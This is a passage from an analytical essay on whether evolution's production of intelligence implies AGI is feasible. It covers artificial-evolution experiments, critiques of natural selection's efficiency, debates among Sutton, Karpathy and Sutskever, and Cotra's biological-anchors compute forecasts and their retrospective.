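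Later systems have changed how the search chooses which agents to build on. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. Natural selection can't look ahead in this way, so here engineers have improved on it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the series with "comparative evolution", a term from its subtitle.

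All of these searches are guided. A language model has learned from human code which changes are likely to work, whereas a random mutation usually breaks a program. People also decide the goal of the search. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer gives AlphaEvolve expert instructions, a first version of the program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

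Human intelligence therefore shapes both the proposals and the goals in these searches, so their success, like that of language models in general, does not support the non-hard premise. But it does show that variation and selection are far more productive when something intelligent supplies the variation, at least on problems where a computer can score the answers.

### Why did the blind searches level off?

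*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard et al., 2019) concluded that the open-endedness of biological evolution "remains out of reach" of artificial-life models. In *The relationship between matter and life* (2001), the roboticist Rodney Brooks had already listed four possible explanations: a few badly chosen parameters, models that are too simple, too little computing power, or something fundamental that nobody has imagined. Ray's work suggests another possibility, that the languages in which artificial organisms are written respond badly to mutation.

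The shortage of computation is certainly enormous. The table gives rough figures for a single run, assuming 100 machine operations per simulated instruction and 10^10 operations per second per modern processor core. The last column compares these figures with Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

| Experiment | Size of run | Operations | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra, longest run | 15 billion instructions | 10^12 | 29 |
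| Avida | 11 billion instructions | 10^12 | 29 |
| Sims's creatures | About 3 hours on 32 processors | 4 × 10^13 | 27 |
| Random programs | Up to 9 × 10^12 instructions | 10^15 | 26 |
| POET | About 10 days on 256 cores | 2 × 10^18 | 23 |

Even POET's run was less than a hundred-millionth the size of Grok 4's training run. If computation is the main problem, the same systems should produce new abilities when run for longer or with larger populations. We can already see that this would not be enough in several cases. Avida's programs had earned every available reward, and Sims's successors had much cheaper computing but did not get much further.

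The second explanation, that the environments are too simple, predicts that evolution will go further before levelling off if the environment is richer. In POET, a richer way of describing the obstacle courses kept new challenges coming, which supports this prediction. In nature, organisms provide much of this richness for each other, as prey, parasites and rivals. Tierra also had parasites and rivals but still levelled off, perhaps because its programs had little to compete over except copying.

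If poor encodings are to blame, a change of language should matter even when the computation and the environment stay the same. It did in the replicator experiments, where a better choice of random bytes made the search 300 times faster. Ray designed Tierra's language with this in mind, because almost every mutation in ordinary machine code produces a program that doesn't work. Tierra has only 32 instructions, and a program finds a piece of code by searching for a matching pattern instead of an exact address, much as one protein finds another by its shape. The encoding explanation also fits Baum's view that the genome gradually became organized in a way that helps evolution search. If he is right, artificial organisms lack something that took natural evolution a very long time to build.

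The last possibility is that researchers are missing a principle. Brooks suggested that it might be a new mathematical idea, no more mysterious than computation but just as necessary for understanding what living systems do. If a principle is missing, plateaus will keep returning however much computation, variety and better encoding researchers add. This is hard to refute because nobody has yet added much of all three at once.

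One of Brooks's examples was computer vision, which he suggested might need an undiscovered organizing principle before it could recognize objects in general. He also thought it unlikely that neural networks would work much better with five layers than with three. Networks with many more layers later learned to recognize objects, largely because of much more data and computation and better design rather than a new principle. Artificial evolution may also need scale and better design more than a new principle, though success in one field is not strong evidence about another.

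### How strongly should the failures count?

Suppose all these experiments together had used 10^22 operations, thousands of times as many as POET's run, and each was a fair attempt to evolve human-level intelligence. If success takes 10^41 operations on average and is equally likely at any point, the chance that one of them would have succeeded by now is about 10^-19. If blind search can never succeed, the chance is zero. We should expect failure in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1.

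The failures count against the idea that intelligence is very easy to evolve. Someone might start by giving equal probability to every order of magnitude between 10^15 and 10^45 for the number of operations needed. Failure after 10^22 operations would practically eliminate the lowest seven of these thirty orders of magnitude, raising the probability that success takes more than 10^40 operations from 17% to 22%. Even this increase overstates the evidence, because the experiments rewarded walking, copying or simple logic, and none was a fair attempt to evolve general intelligence.

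The early plateaus in artificial evolution are more informative than its failure to produce AGI, since life on Earth kept producing new forms long before it produced human intelligence. But natural evolution can also look uneventful on a small scale. Lenski has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving in flasks since 1988, each with hundreds of millions of cells at its daily peak. Only one population evolved a major new ability, feeding on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and it took more than 30,000 generations. The bacteria had not plateaued, as they were still slowly becoming fitter after 50,000 generations, but someone who saw only these flasks would have had little reason to expect that evolution could produce brains.

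The plateaus also bear more on premise 3B than on the non-hard premise. If simulated worlds are too simple or their encodings too brittle, engineers will find it harder to rerun evolution, but evolution on other planets, which have real chemistry, won't be affected. The same would be true if the simulations lack a principle that nature follows everywhere. In either case, evolution could produce intelligence on many planets while every attempt to repeat the process on a computer stalled.

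A blind search with as much computation as Grok 4's training run could be more informative. If it had a rich environment and an encoding designed for evolution, and still levelled off as early as Tierra did, a lack of computation would be a much less convincing explanation.

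## Whether engineers can find what evolution found

Even if evolution often produces human-level intelligence, engineers might not be able to build it. Premise 3A is that if intelligence is non-hard for evolution, building AGI is not extremely difficult for engineers. The usual argument is that natural selection is a wasteful way to search, so people who can plan should do better.

### Where natural selection wastes effort

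Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies in evolution that an engineer could avoid. Selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, so only a small part of it has acted on intelligence. Much of the rest goes into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites, where each side must keep changing to keep up with the other. A cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring, because better brains use more energy and often take longer to mature.

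Dangerous surroundings also reduce the value of learning. If half of a species' members die each year, only 3% survive five years of learning, compared with 77% if one in twenty dies. Programs have no predators, and engineers can supply them with much more energy than a brain uses. A 20-watt brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 60,000 times as much.

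Natural selection leaves no record of failed mutations, so the same lethal ones keep occurring. A human baby has roughly 70 new mutations, and about 9 billion single-letter changes to the human genome are possible. In a population of a million with 40,000 births a year, each change would occur on average about once every 3,000 years, or about 2,000 times since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Selection also can't generalize from failures. If a thousand changes to a protein all ruin it in the same way, a similar change is still as likely to occur as before.

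Evolution can get stuck with a poor design when every small change makes it worse. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. In octopus eyes, the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. An engineer who noticed this fault could start again or use a series of gradually harder tests to guide the design past it.

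For AI, evolution's most important handicap is probably that mutation has no direction, whereas engineers can calculate which changes to a neural network will reduce its error. The standard method, backpropagation, finds which way to adjust every connection (the gradient) with about as much computation as running the network three times. Testing each connection separately in a network with 70 billion of them would take 70 billion runs. But backpropagation requires an error that changes smoothly with the connection strengths, so it helps much less with choosing the network's overall design or deciding what it should learn.

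Shulman and Bostrom guessed that the total saving could be anywhere from 5 to 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude would leave a search 2 billion times as large as Grok 4's training run, and a saving of 10 would leave one 20,000 times as large. With a saving of 25, the K computer could finish the search in about one second. Engineers can clearly search more efficiently than evolution did, but the list of evolution's handicaps doesn't show that they can search efficiently enough to succeed.

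### What evolution had for free

Evolution also had advantages that engineers lack. Animals evolved in the physical world, so nothing had to be simulated. Engineers could test robots in the same world, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that robots would have to learn in real time, so repeating important evolutionary developments might take millions of years. Evolution also ran an enormous number of trials at once and had no deadline. A lineage could go 100 million years without becoming more intelligent, while a research programme may lose its funding after ten years without progress.

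These advantages may have let evolution explore designs that engineers neglect. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a physical chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit had no clock to keep its parts in step. It also worked less well when he disabled certain cells that had no wired path to the output, so it apparently depended on electrical side effects that a designer would have tried to prevent. Brains may similarly depend on chemical processes inside neurons, or on the glial cells around them, that artificial networks leave out. Engineers make their search easier by deciding in advance what the parts will be, but this rules out any design that needs different parts.

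This is a serious objection to premise 3A, because the premise assumes that the designs engineers search include a good one. But the objection does not show that the neglected designs are necessary. Thompson's circuit was also sensitive to temperature, and an engineer can tell two tones apart with a more reliable conventional circuit.

### Birds, aeroplanes and the complexity of the brain

Many people infer from the brain's much greater complexity than artificial networks that AGI is far off. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Computational neuroscientists interviewed for the same article accepted that brains and artificial networks are very different but did not think the difference made the networks a mistake.

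Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the dialogue about flying machines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in 2021 that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be difficult to build. Suppose engineers needed only a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long. He argues that the brain would still look as it does now, for several reasons:

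- Evolved things are usually complicated, even when a simple design would do the same job.
- A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth even more difficult, so selection favours clever ways to save space.
- A childhood ten times longer would give the animal many more chances to die, so selection favours instincts that reduce the need to learn.
- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it finds such refinements at no extra cost.
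- A capable brain with no instincts might not pursue survival and reproduction, so much of the brain's complexity may serve to direct behaviour rather than to make it intelligent.

We should expect a complicated brain whether AGI is easy or hard to build, so the brain's complexity is little evidence either way.

Kokotajlo uses birds and aeroplanes as a precedent. Before the first aeroplanes, people did not understand how buzzards could soar without flapping, and aeroplanes still can't do many things that birds do. Kokotajlo expected that the date of powered flight had depended mainly on how much power engines produced for their weight. He then collected data on engines and found that the Wright brothers flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. In his view, the brothers' insights and experiments determined who flew first but not in which decade. More power increased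 the number of designs that could work, though it would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's machine fly.

Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence and wants to see other cases. Some would be less encouraging. For example, complex bodies evolved separately in animals, land plants and several other groups, yet nobody has built a machine that grows from a single microscopic part and repairs itself. Engineers seldom need one, because they can assemble things in factories. Flight was easier because a powerful engine could make up for a crude wing. The comparison with flight supports premise 3A only if computation can likewise make up for crude design.

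One character in Kokotajlo's dialogue predicts human-level AI within a few years of when engineers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. PaLM's training passed that total in 2022, and Grok 4's used about 500 times that total, but neither produced a system that everyone accepts as AGI. These training runs don't fully test the prediction, because it also requires the network to be as large as a brain. Kokotajlo put the largest network of 2021 at a thousandth of that size. He also said that flight was not strong evidence that AI would arrive at this milestone.

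Kokotajlo says that anyone who argues that a missing feature of the brain makes AGI difficult must show both that AGI needs the feature and that engineers won't soon find it once they have enough computation. His best candidate is learning from little data. An AI system that ran a company could not wait for millions of examples, and researchers had tried for decades to make systems learn as efficiently as people. But he suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about flight control. Later in 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues reported that their system EfficientZero scored higher on average than human testers on a set of Atari games after two hours of play. This weakens the claim that engineers won't soon find the feature, but it doesn't settle the question, because Atari games are far simpler than running a company.

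### How much can a genome hold?

The size of the genome limits how much evolution can have contributed to human learning. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the genome at three gigabytes, its size when stored as ordinary text. At two bits per letter, it fits in 0.75 gigabytes. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that selection preserves only about 8% of the sequence, or some 60 megabytes for the whole body.

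The human genome has changed very little since people invented writing, so it can't contain algebra, the rules of chess or the streets of London, though it can contain instincts and rules for learning. This is good evidence that adults learn most of what they know. The genome is also too small to hold the brain's wiring diagram, but that is weaker evidence, because what a person remembers might still fit. Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that it comes to only about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

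Engineers could therefore write a program as long as evolution's contribution if they knew what to write. But a program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. In the modified SUBLEQ language, for example, a replicator only 25 bytes long never arose by itself.

It is debatable whether training a network is more like evolution or more like one person's learning. The table compares both with the training of Meta's Llama 3 70B, Patel's example of a language model. The human figures are based on assumed rates of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and 20,000 words heard or read a day.

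| | Natural selection | A human life to age 30 | Training Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes | Connections between neurons | 70 billion connection strengths |
| Size of the result | At most 0.75 gigabytes | At least 10^14 connections | 140 gigabytes |
| Starting point | Earlier genomes | A brain grown from a genome | Random numbers |
| Computation | 10^41 FLOP, by Cotra's estimate | 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
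| Words used | None for most of its history | 2 × 10^8 | 10^13 |

Training used about six human lifetimes' worth of computation, but 50,000 lifetimes' worth of words. It adjusts connections directly, as human learning does, and its result is far too large to fit in a genome. But the network starts from random numbers, so training must also supply some of what a child inherits. Training therefore does part of what evolution does and part of what learning does in a lifetime, and the engineers who design the network and its learning method also do some of what evolution did.

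### Sutton's squirrels and Karpathy's ghosts

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks language models learn the wrong way. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he argued that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He also thinks they lack a real goal, so they can't tell during ordinary use whether they have done the right thing. Animals, by contrast, learn from the consequences of their actions all their lives. Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "just a small veneer on the surface".

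Patel replied that people depend heavily on imitation. He cited Henrich's point that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely. Sutton accepted this but considered it a small addition to trial and error. Patel also argued that imitation could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience, and noted that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly working out consequences, whereas facts about the physical world have to be learned.

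Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, disagreed with Sutton about animals. He told Patel in October that a zebra can run within minutes of its birth, so it can't have learned this by trial and error. Evolution built in much of the skill, and what looks like learning in a young animal is often the brain maturing. AI developers don't know how to repeat that process. They train networks to imitate what people have written, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution" because it gives the network built-in abilities from which further learning can start. He thinks the results are more like ghosts than animals. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), written between the two interviews, he suggested that ghosts might be to animals what aeroplanes are to birds.

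Patel objected that evolution supplies a method of learning, while training on text supplies knowledge. Karpathy answered that training supplies both, because the network absorbs facts but also develops general procedures, including the ability to pick up a new pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to its connections. He thinks the facts may even hinder models, because they rely on them too much and do poorly on anything unlike their training data. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

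Patel suggested that learning from a prompt may seem more intelligent than learning during training because the model keeps much more information about each token, a word or piece of a word. Llama 3 70B's connection strengths store about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while its working memory uses 320 kilobytes per token of a prompt, about 35 million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference because a token chosen from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. Most of the 320 kilobytes must therefore be calculations about the text rather than new information from it.

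The disagreement matters for premise 3A because Sutton and Karpathy give evolution different roles. If Karpathy is right, engineers have already found a poor substitute for much of what evolution did. On Sutton's view, evolution's main discovery was a way of learning that we share with squirrels, and language models have not reproduced it. The genome limit is compatible with both views, because compact rules for growing a zebra's brain could give it the ability to run, as the experiment with compressed networks suggests.

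Later contributions narrowed the dispute but did not end it. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, each one token long. He still expected language models to reach AGI first, but thought they would then build systems that followed Sutton's vision. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi rejected Karpathy's claim that people hardly use reinforcement learning for thinking. His evidence was that assuming they do helps him predict his own and other people's behaviour, which is hard for anyone else to check.

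In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, said it was obvious that models generalize much worse than people, according to TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans*. People learn even mathematics and programming faster and more reliably than models do. Our ancestors never did either, so evolution could not have prepared people for those tasks specifically. This suggests that evolution found a better general method of learning, not just useful facts about the ancestral world. Sutskever also suggested that emotions may be an evaluation function built in by evolution, citing a stroke patient who lost his emotions and could no longer make decisions.

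Sutskever's comparison is not completely fair, because adults who learn programming have decades of experience with language, tools and other people. Even so, a model trained on 10^13 words has much more experience of language than they do. If it still learns less efficiently, more text alone probably won't close the gap, and engineers may have to find a better learning method.

### What engineers have achieved so far

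AI research since 2012 provides some evidence of engineers' ingenuity, which evolution can't provide. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a network that recognized objects in photographs far better than its rivals did. Training took about six days on two graphics cards, or roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. On Cotra's figures, the world's animals perform that much computation in 50 billionths of a second. Animals do much more with their eyes than label photographs, but engineers still made a large advance in computer vision with far less computation than evolution used. Language models have since learned to converse, write software and solve Olympiad problems, with training runs at least 14 orders of magnitude smaller than Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation.

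AI systems are still weak at some things that animals do well. Patel remarked to Sutton that AI systems solve difficult mathematical problems, which almost no animal can, but do not keep learning throughout life, as all mammals do. Sutton recognized this as Moravec's paradox. In 1988 Moravec, whose version of the evolutionary argument began this debate, observed that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution having improved perception and movement for far longer than abstract reasoning.

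The paradox is a problem for premise 3A. Crows, octopuses and elephants all learn flexibly from their own experience, so convergent evolution suggests this ability was relatively easy to evolve. Yet engineers have had more trouble with it than with language, which evolved only once. How easily an ability evolved is therefore a poor guide to how soon engineers will reproduce it. Part of the reason is that models could learn language and mathematics from the large amount people had already written, but animals have left no comparable record of how they learn.

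Engineers' progress on these weaknesses has been uneven. In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that AI agents could not yet replace an employee because they could not remember what people told them, or use computers and think reliably enough. He expected solving these problems to take about a decade. By June 2026, in a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he described working software as something that comes out of a tap and suggested that people use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to run giant research projects. Karpathy now works at Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge.

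His later test shows both progress and limits. The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth* reports that he gave Claude Opus 5 a single paragraph from *The Lord of the Rings* and asked for a three-dimensional scene. In about two hours, for roughly ten dollars, it wrote 5,500 lines of code and placed and animated the objects by itself. It also made mistakes, because it could check the moving scene only through screenshots. This problem is different from lacking a method of learning, and better tools might fix it.

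Learning during use may be a deeper problem. Networks trained on something new often lose older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, a company the two men founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In it, Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, but he also calls forgetting "totally curable" with methods he and his colleagues have developed. The lab aims to build a network with a trillion connections that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The company is describing its own plans, so this is better evidence of what engineers are attempting than of what they can do.

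These attempts are more direct evidence about premise 3A than biology is, because they show how hard an ability is for engineers. To use crows or fossils as evidence, we must estimate how hard the ability was for evolution and then guess from that how hard it will be for engineers, and Moravec's paradox suggests that such guesses are unreliable. If another decade of heavy spending still doesn't produce a system that learns from experience as well as a crow does, that will be evidence against the premise, however many times such learning has evolved.

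## What the argument implies for priors and dates

Forecasting AGI from this evidence requires assigning a probability to each amount of computation that might be enough to train it, then estimating when developers could afford that much. Cotra (2020) did both in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the source of the 10^41 FLOP figure. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from AGI but is probably about as hard to achieve.

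Cotra asked how much computation would be enough with the methods of 2020, and combined six guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from how much a person's brain computes while they grow up. Three neural-network anchors assume a network somewhat more powerful than a brain, and differ in its horizon, which is roughly how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. The genome anchor assumes a similar network with only about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes. The evolution anchor is the 10^41 estimate.

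In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn kept this framework but changed the weights. The table compares his best guess with Cotra's.

| Anchor | Median FLOP (Cotra) | Cotra's weight | Hobbhahn's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 10% |
| Network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 24% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 1% |
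| Network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 35% |
| Network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% | 17% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 3% |
| More than any anchor predicts | | 10% | 10% |

### An estimate or a ceiling

A forecast can use the evolution anchor as an estimate of the computation needed for AGI or as an upper limit on it. Using it as an estimate means guessing that engineers' methods will be about as efficient as natural selection, and Cotra gave this guess a weight of 10%. The upper limit requires only that engineers need no more computation than evolution used, and Cotra was about 90% confident that this amount or less would be enough.

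She doubted the estimate because it assumes that engineers' designs and training methods save almost no computation compared with starting natural selection from a random net of a few dozen nerve cells. Animal populations, for example, depend on how many animals an environment can support, so they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. She still left the median at 10^41, partly because she might have undercounted the computation evolution did. For the smallest early animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the neurons.

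Hobbhahn reduced the anchor's weight to 3%, or 5% in a separate forecast that allowed for considerations outside the model. He argued that calculating adjustments to a network is much more efficient than mutation and selection, and that AI systems can skip much of evolution by absorbing human knowledge. Both are reasons to expect that AGI will need less than 10^41 FLOP, which makes the anchor less accurate as an estimate but more reliable as an upper bound.

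Cotra defended the ceiling mainly with evidence about engineers. AI systems had already made substantial progress on recognizing objects and controlling movement, which natural selection strongly favoured in animals, with a tiny fraction of the computation. A run of 10^41 FLOP would also be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything developers could reasonably afford in 2020. She doubted that even an expert could be confident that such a run would fail. She thought someone could defend a 25% probability of failure, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. These reasons would still mostly hold even if evolution had been extraordinarily lucky.

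Other writers have relied more on the upper bound. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that if AI models keep growing and improving at the rates Cotra assumed, the computation required by even her most demanding anchors will probably become affordable this century. Sempere was uncomfortable with treating the evolution anchor as an upper bound, since it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt describe Jennifer Lin's objection that evolution searched a much larger space of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover. Brains have more complicated connections than artificial networks, and their structure changes during life. If a good design lies outside the space that engineers search, they won't find it by adding computation.

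### Erdil's correction for luck

The ceiling also holds only if one run of evolution is enough. Erdil worried that if only one planet in N produces general intelligence, the search that led to us used N planets' worth of trials, and we see only the trial that worked. The ceiling would then be N × 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^47 if one planet in a million succeeds and 10^1041 in the Hard Intelligence scenario. In an infinite universe N could be arbitrarily large, so the ceiling might be useless.

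His partial answer uses the hard-steps result that the chance of success grows as T^n, where T is the time available and n is the number of hard steps. A simulation therefore has to run only N^(1/n) times as long to be N times as likely to succeed. The table applies this to his figure of one success per 10^20 planets and to Hard Intelligence.

| Hard steps | Extra time if 1 planet in 10^20 succeeds | Ceiling in that case | Extra time if 1 in 10^1000 succeeds |
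|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 FLOP | 10^1000 times |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 FLOP | 10^500 times |
| 4 | 100,000 times | 10^46 FLOP | 10^250 times |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 FLOP | 10^100 times |

Erdil first worked with about ten steps, which makes the correction almost negligible. Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's plausible range as 3 to 12 steps, which implies a correction of 6.7 to 1.7 orders of magnitude. But the date of our arrival is also compatible with one or two hard steps, which would make the correction 20 or 10 orders of magnitude. Even with ten steps, the ceiling doesn't hold if success is as rare as in Hard Intelligence.

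The saving also comes only from running the simulation longer, which is harder than simulating more planets. Engineers can simulate more planets side by side by adding processors, but they have to simulate generations in order because each depends on the one before. If a faithful simulation had to cover the 600 million years since the first neurons in ten years, a nerve signal that lasts a thousandth of a second would have to pass in less than a tenth of one clock cycle of a 5-gigahertz processor. Erdil's correction would make the simulation run a hundred times as long, or 100,000 times as long with four steps. Engineers might avoid this limit by testing animals without simulating their whole lives, but then they would no longer be repeating what evolution did.

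The T^n rule breaks down as success becomes likely, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If ten hard steps are equally difficult and the chance of completing them all in one habitable window is 10^-20, a run 100 times as long has only about a 2% chance of success, and an even chance takes about 210 times as long. This error is small compared with the one that arises if the steps differ in difficulty. Suppose nine of the steps would each take ten habitable windows on average, and the tenth is hard enough to make the overall chance the same 10^-20. A longer run would soon complete the nine, but the tenth would take so much longer that an even chance of success requires a run nearly 18,000 times as long. We cannot tell from the dates in Earth's history which of these cases we are in.

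Finally, only the steps that engineers must repeat should count. If the ten steps are equally difficult and just one matters for AI, the correction is little more than one order of magnitude, because an even chance of getting past that step takes about 15 windows. If that one step accounts for nearly all the improbability, the correction is about 20 orders of magnitude. Erdil's limit of six is reasonable if the difficulty is spread over several steps, or if most of it lies in steps like photosynthesis that engineers can bypass, but it is too low if one step that engineers must repeat was extremely hard.

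### A worked example

Let h be the probability that a hard step relevant to AI remains, meaning one that evolution passed by luck and engineers have not yet solved or avoided. If no such step remains, 10^41 FLOP is enough. If one does, we cannot infer from Earth's success how much computation engineers need, and we have to rely on other evidence, such as the progress of AI research. We therefore give the 10^41 FLOP ceiling a weight of 1 − h.

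Let G be the probability, judged from that other evidence alone, that 10^41 FLOP is enough. Then

P(10^41 FLOP is enough) = (1 − h) + hG

The ceiling also affects smaller amounts. Let g be the probability, again from the other evidence alone, that some smaller amount is enough. If the ceiling holds, we can discard every possibility above it and scale up the rest, so that g becomes g/G. Taking both cases together gives

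P(the smaller amount is enough) = g × [(1 − h)/G + h]

The numbers below, for a sceptic and an optimist, are invented for illustration. The sceptic would otherwise give 10^41 FLOP only a 30% chance of being enough, and the optimist would give it 80%. The smaller amount is 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

| | Without evolutionary evidence | h = 50% | h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
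| Sceptic: 10^41 FLOP is enough | 30% | 65% | 97% |
| Sceptic: 10^30 FLOP is enough | 5% | 11% | 16% |
| Optimist: 10^41 FLOP is enough | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Optimist: 10^30 FLOP is enough | 50% | 56% | 62% |

The low value of h might suit someone who accepts SIA, which favours worlds where intelligence evolves often. It shouldn't be zero, because the lack of visible alien civilizations and the possibility of simulated observers both weaken SIA's support for such worlds. The higher value might suit someone who accepts SSA with a reference class of evolved observers. Under that view, crows and octopuses are evidence against a hard step between the first brains and theirs, but one could still have occurred in an earlier ancestor that all these animals share, or between apes and humans. Someone who accepts SSA and has a very wide prior might choose 90%, while someone who accepts it and trusts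 gradual evolution might choose 10%.

The choice of h matters much more to the sceptic than to the optimist. The sceptic's confidence that AGI is feasible at all depends on it, while for the optimist it changes the probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough by only six percentage points. The example favours the evolutionary argument, though, because it assumes that 10^41 FLOP would cover everything a rerun of evolution needs, including the environment.

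### From computation to dates

Forecasters usually measure progress in effective compute, which multiplies the computation in a training run by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same run counts double. Grok 4's training run was about 2 × 10^14 times smaller than Cotra's ceiling, a gap of just over 14 orders of magnitude. If effective compute multiplies by r each year, closing the gap takes

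years = log(2 × 10^14) / log r

At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, this would take about 26 years, which puts the date around 2051. At 10.7 times a year, it would take about 14 years, or until around 2039. Cotra's forecast implied the slower rate, but the faster one is closer to what happened. Since her ceiling refers to the methods of 2020, we could also count the improvement in algorithms between then and Grok 4, which would make the 2039 date about two years earlier.

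Each extra order of magnitude in the ceiling adds about 1.8 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. Erdil's six orders would add 11 years or 6, and a correction of 20 orders would add 36 or 19. These delays are short because the calculation assumes that exponential growth never stops. The blogger Nostalgebraist made a related criticism of Cotra's model. If Moore's law continues indefinitely, there will eventually be enough computation for anything, including a simulation of evolution, so the result depends mostly on the assumption about growth.

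Neither rate can be relied on for that long. Suppose the faster rate consists of training computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. After 14 years, the largest training run would use about 60 million times as much computation as Grok 4's. Even if chips became a thousand times as energy-efficient, the run would need more than half the electricity the world now generates in a year. According to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, she built in limits of this kind. She assumed that the price of computation would level off after falling by a factor of a million, and that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest economy's annual output on a training run.

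Algorithms may also improve more slowly once the easier gains are gone, especially if researchers have less new computation for experiments. Progress could instead speed up if AI systems do more of the research, as Hobbhahn expected. Researchers measure efficiency gains on tasks that AI systems can already do, so nobody knows whether the computation needed to rerun evolution has fallen at a similar rate.

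### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of the forecast's assumptions held up well. Developers did build much larger data centres, and the extra computation did produce better systems. The main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% each year, but it roughly tripled each year. That accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the forecast and actual growth rates, on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest comes from smaller errors in the same direction, such as ignoring that developers would train their models for longer.

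Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet at recognizing images had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3.5 years because she expected slower progress on a transformative task than on a narrow one with a clear benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where more gains remain, than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

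The anchors made little difference to the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, the high and low ones roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. As a crude check, we can treat each anchor in the first table as a single number. The median is then the medium-horizon network's 3 × 10^34 FLOP, whether the evolution anchor has Cotra's 10% weight or Hobbhahn's 3%. The retrospective mistakenly gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP instead of 10^41, but this doesn't affect its conclusion because both values are far above the median. Hobbhahn's median of 2036 came mostly from assuming faster algorithmic progress and a smaller network.

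The retrospective supports firmer conclusions about the growth rates than about the amount of computation AGI requires. It reports that John Crox put updated growth rates into Tom Davidson's later extension of Cotra's model and got a date of about 2030. Many people now expect a similar date, but this is weak confirmation because the same rapid progress has shaped their expectations.

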